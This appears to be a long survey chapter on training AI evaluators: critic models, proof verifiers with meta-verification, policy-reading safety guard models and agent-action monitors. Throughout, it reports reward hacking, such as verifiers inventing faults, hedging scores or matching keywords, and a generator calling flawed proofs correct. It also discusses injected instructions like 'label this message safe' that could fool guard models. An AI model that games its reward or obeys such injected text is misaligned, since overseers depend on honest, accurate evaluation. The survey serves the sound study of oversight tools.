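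reward-model score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique comments on two passages and scores 1.0, while another comments on four and scores 0.7. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 1.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the longer one ranks higher, with 1.5 against 1.4. McAleese and colleagues did not know which bonus would produce the best training data for ChatGPT, because finding out would require a separate round of RLHF data collection for each setting.

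People can also filter the comments. In one test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than critiques by unaided contractors. Other contractors preferred the edited critiques to those of unaided contractors in 60% of comparisons, slightly below the 63% for CriticGPT alone. But OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem.

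That risk complicates another of CriticGPT's results. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the person found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic probably found errors that people had missed, but the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some reviewers may have accepted a persuasive false claim.

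OpenAI's later code reviewer, part of its Codex coding system, puts avoiding false alarms first. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 10 minutes, the comment needs more than a 75% chance.

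Trębacz and colleagues argue that an evaluator used as a reward needs different priorities from one that reviews real projects. It should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it is oversensitive, and it can use information about the task that a deployed reviewer wouldn't have. They therefore treat training the deployed reviewer as a separate task.

Programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Unlike CriticGPT's tests, this provides evidence from real work. However, a programmer may change code without confirming that the fault was real, and often uses Codex to make the change.

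### DeepSeekMath-V2 and its meta-verifier

A mathematical proof has no test suite to run and often no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,503 problems that require proofs, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. A language model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed proof.

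The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and writes an analysis that lists any faults and ends with a score. Shao and colleagues trained it with GRPO. If it followed the required format, its reward was

1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

This formula leaves some room for hedging. If the three expert scores are equally common, a verifier that always answers 0.5 earns 1 on a third of the proofs and 0.5 on the rest, an average of 0.67. Always answering 0, or always answering 1, earns an average of 0.5. For a single proof, 0.5 is the best answer unless the evidence makes an expert score of 0 or 1 more than 50% likely.

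The larger problem is that the formula, like a reward for verdicts alone, does not depend on the verifier's analysis, so a verifier can give a flawed proof the correct score while inventing the fault. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added meta-verification, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score.

Experts first graded a set of the verifier's analyses. An analysis scores 0 if every fault it reports is wrong, and 0.5 if some are wrong and some are right. It also scores 0.5 if the faults are real but it misdescribes something in the proof or gives a score that doesn't follow from them. Otherwise it scores 1. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. They then trained the verifier again with the reward

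format × score accuracy × meta-verifier's grade.

Multiplying the terms prevents a good result on one from making up for a zero on another. The table applies when the format is correct and the meta-verifier grades correctly.

| Expert score | Verifier's analysis | Reward without meta-verification | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real fatal error, score 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Invented error, score 0 | 1 | 0 |
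| 0 | One real and one invented error, score 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | No errors, score 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | No errors, score 1 | 0 | 0 |

Meta-verification also changes which kind of hedging gets the most reward. A verifier that always answers 0.5 must now either invent faults or report none. If it invents faults, it gets no reward on a perfect proof and risks getting none on the others. If it reports none, its score doesn't match its analysis, and its average reward falls from 0.67 to 0.33. A verifier that accepts every proof still averages 0.5, because the meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the score accuracy term penalises a missed error, so a verifier that suspects a proof is wrong but can't find the fault may do best to accept it.

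After the additional training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that gave these grades had also supplied the training reward, so part of the rise could come from analyses that it grades higher but that are no more truthful. Shao and colleagues report no expert grades for the analyses before and after training.

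Kong and colleagues avoided this problem by training one verifier on verdicts alone and another with a reward that also covered its reasons, then comparing both verifiers' verdicts with expert labels. The first rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs and the second 72.1%, and they accepted almost the same share of valid ones. This suggests that checking the reasons can also improve the verdicts, though the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs. Their meta-verifier also had an easier task than DeepSeek's because it could compare each analysis with an expert's account of the same proof. Its grades agreed with experts' in 96.7% of cases.

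### Automatic labelling by repeated verification

As the proof generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with a procedure that works as follows:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof *n* times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system runs *m* meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
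3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of these are valid, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no analysis has a confirmed fault, the proof receives the label 1. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose *n* is 8, *m* is 5 and *k* is 2. Five of the eight analyses find nothing wrong, one gives the proof 0.5 and two give it 0. If at least three of the five meta-verifications for each analysis that gave 0 confirm it, the proof gets the label 0. If only one of those two analyses is confirmed, the proof gets no automatic label.

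Repeating the analysis helps when the verifier finds a fault only some of the time. If each of eight independent analyses has a 20% chance of finding the fault, there is an 83% chance that at least one finds it and a 50% chance that at least two do. But if the verifier can never recognise a certain kind of error, all eight analyses will miss it, and the flawed proof will enter the next round of training with a label of 1.

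Results from Kong and colleagues suggest that a verifier repeats many of its mistakes when it checks the same proof again. Their trained verifier rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 81.4% of valid ones. They then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted only the proofs that passed every time, which rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of valid ones. If the mistakes had been independent across runs, this method would have rejected nearly every invalid proof and accepted only about a fifth of the valid ones.

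The automatic procedure supplied all the new labels in DeepSeekMath-V2's last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but do not give the rate of agreement.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) implemented a simpler version of the idea with prompts alone, before anyone had trained a meta-verifier. Its pipeline prompted a model to list the faults in a solution, reviewed that list, and used it to revise the solution. The pipeline accepted the result only after it passed five checks.

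### The generator's reward

The verifier's main use was to reward a proof generator. Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier could easily find faults. They therefore trained the generator to write a self-analysis after each proof, in the same form as the verifier's. If the format was correct, the reward was

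0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-score accuracy × meta-verification grade of the self-analysis.

The verifier scored the proof, and self-score accuracy measured how close the generator's score for its own proof came to the verifier's. A perfect proof with an accurate self-analysis earned a total reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof earned 0.24 if the generator scored it 0 and correctly described what was wrong, but 0 if the generator called it perfect. A proof with minor errors earned 0.62 with an accurate self-analysis and 0.50 if the generator called it perfect.

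The generator therefore always gets a higher reward for reporting errors accurately than for denying them, and a still higher reward for fixing them. However, these rewards depend on the verifier's score, so a flawed proof that the verifier scores as perfect also receives a reward of 1 if the generator calls it perfect.

DeepSeekMath-V2's headline results come from a search that used far more computation than a single attempt. The search started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. DeepSeek's experts also graded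 its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems.

Other results in *DeepSeekMath-V2* rely on grades from the system's own verifier. These include the comparison in which the generator beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, and the test in which proofs improved over repeated revisions. That comparison may favour the generator, because it was trained to earn high scores from a verifier of this kind and the rival models were not. The expert-graded results are stronger evidence that the whole system works, but they don't show how much meta-verification contributed, because the contests did not include a version trained without it.

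### Other ways to train on the fault

Rewarding a model's critiques as well as its answers can make it better at recognising its own errors. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained one model to solve mathematics problems and criticise its own work. After supervised training, the model recognised 98.8% of its correct answers but only 11.4% of its wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answers and their format raised the share of wrong answers it recognised to 21.2%, and adding a reward for the critiques raised it to 42.6%.

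Training can still reward critiques regardless of their content. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers whose reward depended on a single verdict, valid or invalid. Some analyses that looped, interrupted themselves or broke off abruptly still ended in the right verdict and earned reward. Once such text appeared, the verifiers often degraded severely within 5 to 10 training steps. Yang and colleagues had another language model inspect each analysis and withhold the reward if the text was malformed. This inspection, together with a change to how training weighted long and short analyses, kept training stable, and their 32-billion-parameter verifier reached 82.4% accuracy on human-labelled proofs, up from 72.5% before training. However, the inspecting model does not check the mathematics, so a well-written analysis that invents a fault would pass inspection.

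Requiring the verifier to locate the error is a stricter test. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model wrote each proof in ordinary sentences, with a Lean version of each sentence. The first step that failed in Lean and all later steps were labelled "incorrect". A second model removed the proofs that had failed only because of Lean's syntax.

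The verifier's reward was 0.7 times a step score plus 0.3 for the right overall verdict. For a proof that goes wrong partway through, the step score is

share of correct steps labelled correct × share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect.

Suppose the last two of six steps are incorrect. A verifier that flags only the sixth step gets a step score of 1 × 0.5 and a total reward of 0.65. A verifier that calls every step incorrect receives 0.3, for the verdict alone, and one that calls every step correct receives 0. Both shortcuts therefore get little or no reward, but a verifier can still flag the right step and give a bad explanation for it.

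Training on these labels raised a 4-billion-parameter verifier's score from 48.2% to 74.7% on held-out proofs, where it had to label every step correctly. The same model trained on PRM800K, an older set of about 800,000 human step labels, scored 60.3%. This comparison favours the first verifier because the held-out proofs came from the same Lean procedure as its training labels. The first verifier also scored higher on three of four outside benchmarks, but scored lower on ProcessBench, with 74.9 against 83.0.

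Even labels from a formal checker contain errors. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of the two most common types of mathematical error, and judged 13 of each 30 to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that most of these sound steps were correct in ordinary language, but their Lean versions had failed for technical reasons. Lean checks the formal step exactly, but its result can't establish with certainty whether the ordinary-language step is correct.

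In programming, running the code can serve a similar purpose. *ExecuCritic* (2026) ties the fault a critic reports to what happens when the program runs. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method scored an average of 3.4 points higher across six benchmarks than training a coding model alone.

When an answer can't be executed or formally checked, a developer can test whether a critique leads to a better answer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) defines one reward that compares the revised answer with the original without considering the critique. A critic could earn this reward with an invented fault if the generator happened to improve something else while revising. Another reward uses both answers and the critique to assess whether the critique identified a real weakness and whether the revision improved it. This addresses the problem of invented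 faults, but the reward again depends on a language model's judgment of whether a fault is real.

Inserted errors avoid that dependence because whoever inserts an error knows where it is. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) automated the approach for answers about data tables, using simple rules to insert four types of mistake, and trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on the results. Rules are cheaper than the contractors used for CriticGPT, but they produce only the mistakes someone thought to write a rule for.

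### Checking the meta-verifier

Meta-verification assumes that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In the study, gpt-oss-120b judged both whole solutions to research-level mathematics problems and individual faults that a model had proposed. AUROC, the chance that an evaluator ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing), was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for individual faults.

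Their system therefore uses one component to propose as many faults as possible and another, the validator, to reject those that are invented or minor. They trained the validator with GRPO. One test used 100 Putnam problems, with thresholds set to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. Simple voting by gpt-oss-120b rejected 38.4% of the invalid solutions, separating the two tasks raised this to 70.4%, and training the validator raised it to 89.6%. Training added about four points on the research-level problems, but on a third benchmark the trained validator did slightly worse than the untrained one.

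Training on an easier task still requires correct labels. Nie and colleagues could label every fault proposed in a valid solution as not substantial. For invalid solutions, they gave an untrained validator the reference answer, ran it five times and kept a fault as real if at least three runs agreed. The trained validator can therefore learn mistakes that the untrained one makes even with the reference answer.

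DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier was first trained on expert grades, but its later checks were less independent. After the combined training, one model could perform both verification and meta-verification, and the automatic labelling procedure used both abilities to label the verifier's next training data. If that model has learned a false mathematical claim, it may report a nonexistent error based on that claim and then confirm the error.

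A meta-verifier may also accept a reported fault as real because the analysis describes it convincingly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a related problem in judges checking solutions to visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. In 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong solution, it had checked the work against the solver's proposed rule instead of the puzzle itself. The study did not test meta-verifiers, but they too read another model's account of a problem before judging it.

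A model added to check the meta-verifier would itself need checking, so at some point the evidence has to come from outside the models. Experts can provide it without reading every output. *QED* (2026) used a prompted verifier, based on GPT-5.5, to screen 214 candidate proofs in research mathematics. The verifier accepted 17, and experts upheld all of them. With so few proofs, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16%. The number of correct proofs the verifier rejected is unknown, because the experts reviewed only those it accepted.

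Experts can check reported faults in the same way. Nie and colleagues ran their system on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and report that it found mistakes in every one. They also report that the original authors confirmed errors it had found in published papers. An author's confirmation is direct evidence that a fault is real, unlike a higher grade from a meta-verifier.

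## Training evaluators to detect unsafe outputs

Whether a message is acceptable depends on the service where it appears, unlike whether a mathematical proof is correct. For example, a video game forum may ban posts that explain how to cheat, while most other sites have no reason to. The only standard for grading safety is a set of rules and people's interpretation of them, and the rules change as companies launch products and discover new kinds of misuse.

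Violations are also rare in ordinary use, so a guard model that does well on a test can still produce mostly false alarms in deployment. For example, a model might catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 3% of acceptable messages. On a test in which half the messages are violations, 96% of its flags would be correct, but fewer than 3% would be correct if only one message in 1,000 were a violation.

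The two kinds of mistake also differ in how much harm they do. Missing a request for help with a biological weapon could be disastrous, while a false alarm might only block a student's homework question. Most of the training rewards described below still penalise both equally, so developers have to set the balance in other ways, such as by writing a stricter policy.

### Fixed categories and written policies

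A traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, it has to infer the rules behind the labels from what the unsafe examples have in common, because it is never given the rules themselves. The classifier is fast and cheap to run, but a developer who changes the rules has to retrain it.

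Other guard models read the written policy each time they grade content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons in text about how the policy applies, and gives a conclusion. The developer can change a rule by editing the policy.

*SafePro* (2026) compared the two approaches on unsafe instructions to professional agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, given a policy written to match the benchmark's definition of unsafe, detected 50.5% of the instructions. Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, detected 10.9%. Much of the difference may come from telling only one model what to look for.

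### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

The gpt-oss-safeguard models are an open version of an approach that OpenAI first developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train Safety Reasoner to label content according to a policy, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) says that training put no direct pressure on the reasoning of the gpt-oss-safeguard models, because OpenAI wants developers to be able to study how the models reach their decisions. The drawback is that the reasoning can contain invented material, including statements that do not reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply.

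Safety Reasoner is too slow and expensive to check everything. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first select the content that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. OpenAI chooses these classifiers for high recall, meaning that they catch most of the relevant content, even if they also select a lot of harmless content.

This arrangement also reduces false alarms. Suppose a small classifier forwards 95% of violations and 2% of acceptable messages to the guard model from the earlier example. Out of 100,000 messages with 100 violations, the guard model receives about 2,090 and flags 76 violations and about 60 acceptable messages. More than half the flags are now correct, but the system misses 24 violations instead of 20. The calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is probably optimistic.

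When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and can block them in real time. In other cases it runs in the background so users don't have to wait.

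### Accuracy under several policies

In OpenAI's main test, a model receives several policies at once and gets credit for an input only if it labels that input correctly under every policy. The table shows this multi-policy accuracy alongside F1 scores on two public datasets, all in percent. F1 is high only when a model has both high precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and high recall.

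| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before tuning | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before tuning | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The exact-match rule is strict because one wrong label makes the whole example count as wrong. With five policies and independent mistakes, a model that is right 90% of the time on each policy would score 59%. The rule also magnifies differences between models. Under the same assumptions, scores of 46.3% and 32.5% correspond to about 86% and 80% accuracy on each policy.

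That may partly explain why tuning added 11 to 14 points on the internal test but only 2.5 to 4.2 points of F1 on the public datasets. Another possible reason is that the internal test resembles the training tasks more closely. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the untuned models had none of the additional training.

An independent test suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard handles separate rules much better than rules that interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty. The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, so one rule can cancel or tighten another. The hardest level rewrites the policies using invented concepts, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety. A model succeeds only if it names exactly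 the rules that the conversation breaks.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Interacting rules | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

When the models judged one rule at a time, the researchers also supplied the parts of the policy that affected that rule. With this help, gpt-oss-safeguard's score on interacting rules rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, so its main difficulty seems to be working out how the rules fit together. A developer could organise a policy the same way, but would have to run the model once per rule.

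Even on independent rules, models often matched keywords without checking the context. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a chatbot that quoted or rejected a prohibited claim as if it had endorsed the claim. Some apparent errors may be faults in the benchmark, because language models wrote and labelled it. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time.

### Limits of gpt-oss-safeguard

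OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. A written policy is most useful when the rules change quickly or there are too few examples to train a classifier.

Tuning also made the models worse at some tests of instruction hierarchy, which check whether a model follows its operator's instructions when a user contradicts them. In one test, a system message forbids a phrase and the user tries to trick the model into producing it. The 120-billion-parameter model's success rate at resisting fell from 91.2% to 80.7% after tuning, and the smaller model's fell from 79.3% to 64.2%. When the ban came from the developer's message, the smaller model's rate fell from 66.1% to 43.9%. Some scores held steady or improved, and the larger model became much better at keeping its system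 prompt secret.

OpenAI does not know why the scores fell. It considers the scores less important for these models because it advises against letting users chat with the models directly. However, a guard model reads text from people who may want to deceive it, and that text can include instructions such as "label this message safe". The tests did not place instructions inside the content the model was grading, so they don't show how often such an attack would work.

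### Reliance on the policy text

A guard model can be given a policy and still rely mostly on patterns learned in training. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by taking messages that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, which changed the correct verdict to "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard model designed for user-written rules, changed its verdict correctly in 36% of cases. The general model Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Merely reordering the rules reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

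They conclude that specialised training eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. The general model's higher figure may partly reflect a tendency to answer "safe", since its F1 was only 26.9% with the full policy. But that wouldn't explain why the order of the rules affected DynaGuard so much.

Training data can discourage such habits by making the same content safe under one policy and unsafe under another. To train *SingGuard* (2026), a guard model for text and images, Ant Group edited rules and then relabelled the content. Adding an exemption, for instance, could turn an unsafe example into a safe one. SingGuard reached 74% accuracy under changing rules, compared with 65% for the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B. Its training combined supervised learning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

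### Guard models trained with GRPO

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, also varied the policy during training. They combined 19 sets of safety categories, containing 167 policies in total, and showed the model a different selection with each example. The model had to decide whether the content was safe and, if not, which policy it violated. The reward was

format × (weight 1 × correct safety label + weight 2 × correct category),

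where the two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, a model that recognises unsafe content but names the wrong policy earns 0.5. The format term is there because early versions sometimes switched languages or repeated themselves. It is 0 for these faults and 0.5 for a response that continues too long after its reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from 1,383 analyses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had seen the correct labels.

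In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a much larger supervised stage, with 181,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. They then sampled several verdicts on each example and kept only the examples that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This saves computation, because GRPO provides no training signal when all the verdicts on an example receive the same reward. But it also removes every example that the model always gets wrong, including any kind of harm that it never detects.

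The model earns a reward of 0.5 for a correct verdict on the user's prompt and another 0.5 for a correct verdict on the response. If both are correct, it loses some reward for exceeding a target length. This penalty doesn't apply if either verdict is wrong, so the model has no incentive to cut its reasoning short on cases it hasn't solved.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, skipped supervised training and applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model for text and images. They had three models label about 87,000 examples and kept the labels on which at least two agreed. During training, they shuffled the list of safety categories and sometimes removed the correct one, so that the model had to recognise that no listed category fitted and invent a name for the risk.

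ProGuard earns a reward of 1 for each correct safety verdict and up to 1 more for identifying the risk category. Half of the category reward depends on recognising whether the risk fits a category on the list. The other half depends on choosing the right category or, if it is missing, on how close the name ProGuard invents is in meaning to a set of synonyms. When people compared pairs of invented names, they agreed with the reward's ranking more than 80% of the time in every category, though the test excluded pairs with nearly equal scores.

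Yu and colleagues ran seven tests with half the categories removed. ProGuard's F1 for recognising risks that no remaining category covered ranged from 57% to 68%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 15% and 43%, because it tended to force these risks into the remaining categories. The researchers also scored the names the models invented for these risks, using the formula that had rewarded ProGuard in training. That should favour ProGuard, but Gemini's names scored higher on two of the seven tests.

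### Judging the actions of agents

Researchers have also begun to train guard models that judge agents' actions. Sending a file may look harmless on its own, even if the agent took the file from a confidential folder two steps earlier. *BraveGuard* (2026) therefore trains guard models on complete records of what an agent did.

*StepGuard* (2026) covers finished records and actions an agent is about to take. Judging an action in advance can prevent harm, but the result isn't yet available to the guard model. *StepGuard* also distinguishes between a source of risk and an unsafe act. An agent that recognises and ignores malicious instructions on a web page has behaved safely.

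Developers can carry out an agent's actions and observe what happens, which provides some of the ground truth that conversations lack. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran agents' tool calls in test environments and used the outcomes to help label them. A guard model fine-tuned on these examples reduced the attack success rate by 40–44% relative to putting the policy in the agent's prompt, and the system rejected fewer harmless requests.

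*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train guard models to list every rule an agent broke, under policies of up to 100 rules. A perfect list earns a reward of 1. If the agent broke two rules, reporting only one earns 0.33, while reporting both and adding a false one earns 0.50. Missing every violation earns −0.5, as does reporting a violation when the agent broke no rules.

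On AdaGuard's own test, where half the agents broke a rule, the 8-billion-parameter version caught 82% of the violators and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. It listed exactly the right rules in 77% of cases. GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the violators but wrongly flagged 42% of the others, so the better choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. On DynaBench, an outside test of user-written rules, GPT-5.2 was more accurate than AdaGuard (83% against 77%). Some of AdaGuard's advantage on its own test probably comes from training on similar data.

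A guard model may also have to find the relevant policy. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to retrieve up to five policies from a library and then judge the agent. The reward has separate terms for format, retrieving the correct policy and the verdict. During GRPO, the model's rate of retrieving the correct policy rose from about 94.4% to 98.5%.

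The average number of policies the model retrieved also rose, from 1.9 to 3.2. The reward has no penalty for retrieving more, and each extra policy is another chance to include the right one. Jiang and colleagues point out that the model rarely chose the decoy policies they had added, which suggests it wasn't retrieving at random. But the higher success rate doesn't show that it became more precise.

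RePolicy's average F1 on six sets of agent records was 88.2%, compared with 84.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The largest set contains only unsafe records, so a model that flagged everything would score 100% on it.

Most of these guard models look for forbidden actions. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) argues that they therefore overlook obligations that an agent fails to meet. An agent that deletes a customer's account with permission but never sends the required confirmation may pass a check for forbidden actions.

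### The contribution of reinforcement learning

Several of these studies tested the same model before and after reinforcement learning. All results are in percent.

| Guard model | Measure | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSPR, 7B | Safety label, accuracy | 81.9 | 85.7 |
| GSPR, 7B | Category, accuracy | 68.4 | 78.3 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 7B | Harmful prompts, F1 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
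| GuardReasoner-Omni, 7B | Harmful responses, F1 | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| RePolicy, 4B | Unsafe agent records, average F1 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| AdaGuard, 8B | Exact list of broken rules, own test | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| AdaGuard, 4B | Exact list of broken rules, own test | 77.2 | 76.6 |

GSPR gained the most from reinforcement learning and had by far the smallest supervised stage. The other models first trained on about 11,000 to 181,000 supervised examples, and reinforcement learning then changed their scores by about a point. GSPR's supervised examples were only a sample of its training data, so some of its gain may come from training on more labelled content. Its gain was smaller on categories it had not trained on, at 2.7 points for safety labels and about 7 points for category labels.

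A small average gain can hide a large loss on one set of records. RePolicy improved on five of its six sets, but its F1 fell from 72.2% to 62.8% on OpenAgentSafety, which has only 289 records of agents using real tools. Feng and colleagues warn that they evaluated AdaGuard's supervised versions with slightly different settings, so AdaGuard's differences of about a point are weak evidence of a gain or a loss.

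Reinforcement learning had a clearer effect on reasoning length. GuardReasoner-Omni's responses shrank from about 280 tokens to 177 with no loss of accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues removed the length penalty, accuracy improved by a similar amount but the responses stayed the same length. For a guard model that checks every message, shorter responses may matter more than one point of F1.

Evidence is mixed on whether supervised training should come before reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter GSPR model identified the right category in 78.3% of cases with the full method, but in only 54.1% without supervised training. A version based on the newer Qwen3-8B lost only about 4 percentage points without supervised training, but it mixed languages in 15.6% of its responses, compared with almost none after supervised training. Yu and colleagues trained ProGuard with and without a supervised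 stage of 2,000 examples, and neither version was clearly better. Its reasoning averaged 114 tokens with the supervised stage, compared with 52 without it.

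## How evaluators drift from human judgement during training

An evaluator's training reward can rise while its judgement moves away from that of informed people. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained two versions of a judge with GRPO. They rewarded one for correct verdicts alone and the other only when its verdict was correct and its reasons matched those of human experts. Both became equally good at choosing the right answer in training, but the first judge's reasons moved steadily away from the experts'.

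### Rewards and explanations

Wang and colleagues compared the judge's reasons with those of experts, using a dataset in which experts had explained why they preferred one answer to another. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and another model counted how many of them appeared in the judge's list of reasons. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one expert point, so a vague reason couldn't match several.

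In one example, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters each for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer the experts preferred. o3 pointed out that the other answer exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini praised the better answer's emojis and its heading, which said the adverts were under 100 characters, but didn't check their length. Its explanation matched none of the experts' four points.

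The table shows how training changed the reasons of a Qwen3 judge.

| Judge | Expert points matched, general test | Expert points matched, creative writing | Reasons that praise one answer without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

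A judge's reasons can be right even when they match the experts' poorly, because an answer can have faults that the experts didn't mention. Even the best general models matched only about 40% of the points. The rise in one-sided praise is clearer evidence of drift, although a language model counted the cases.

Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% for the verdict-only version. But the reasons improved much less on creative writing than on the general test. The general test came from the same dataset as the training examples, whereas a different group of people had annotated the creative writing. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

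Rewarding a model for its explanations requires a way to grade them, and a model can easily game a crude method. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained GuardAdvisor, a 7-billion-parameter guard model, to label a user's request harmful or harmless and explain why. If GuardAdvisor flags a concern, the system adds the explanation to the request so the chatbot can answer with care instead of refusing automatically.

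An early version of GuardAdvisor's reward counted the keywords that its output shared with a reference answer. This reward rose almost to its maximum within the first six training steps. One output that earned a high reward labelled a request harmless, then explained that the request was harmful because it asked for places in the UK that sell alcohol without checking ages.

Huang and colleagues replaced the keyword count with a language model that gives a reward of 1 only if the output passes three checks:

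- It contains exactly one valid label.
- The label matches the reference label.
- The explanation fits the label and broadly agrees with the reference explanation.

The output about alcohol fails the third check. However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reference explanations to justify correct labels it had been given, so they may contain errors. Huang and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of a guard model trained on the keyword reward, so it is unclear how much harm the flaw would have done.

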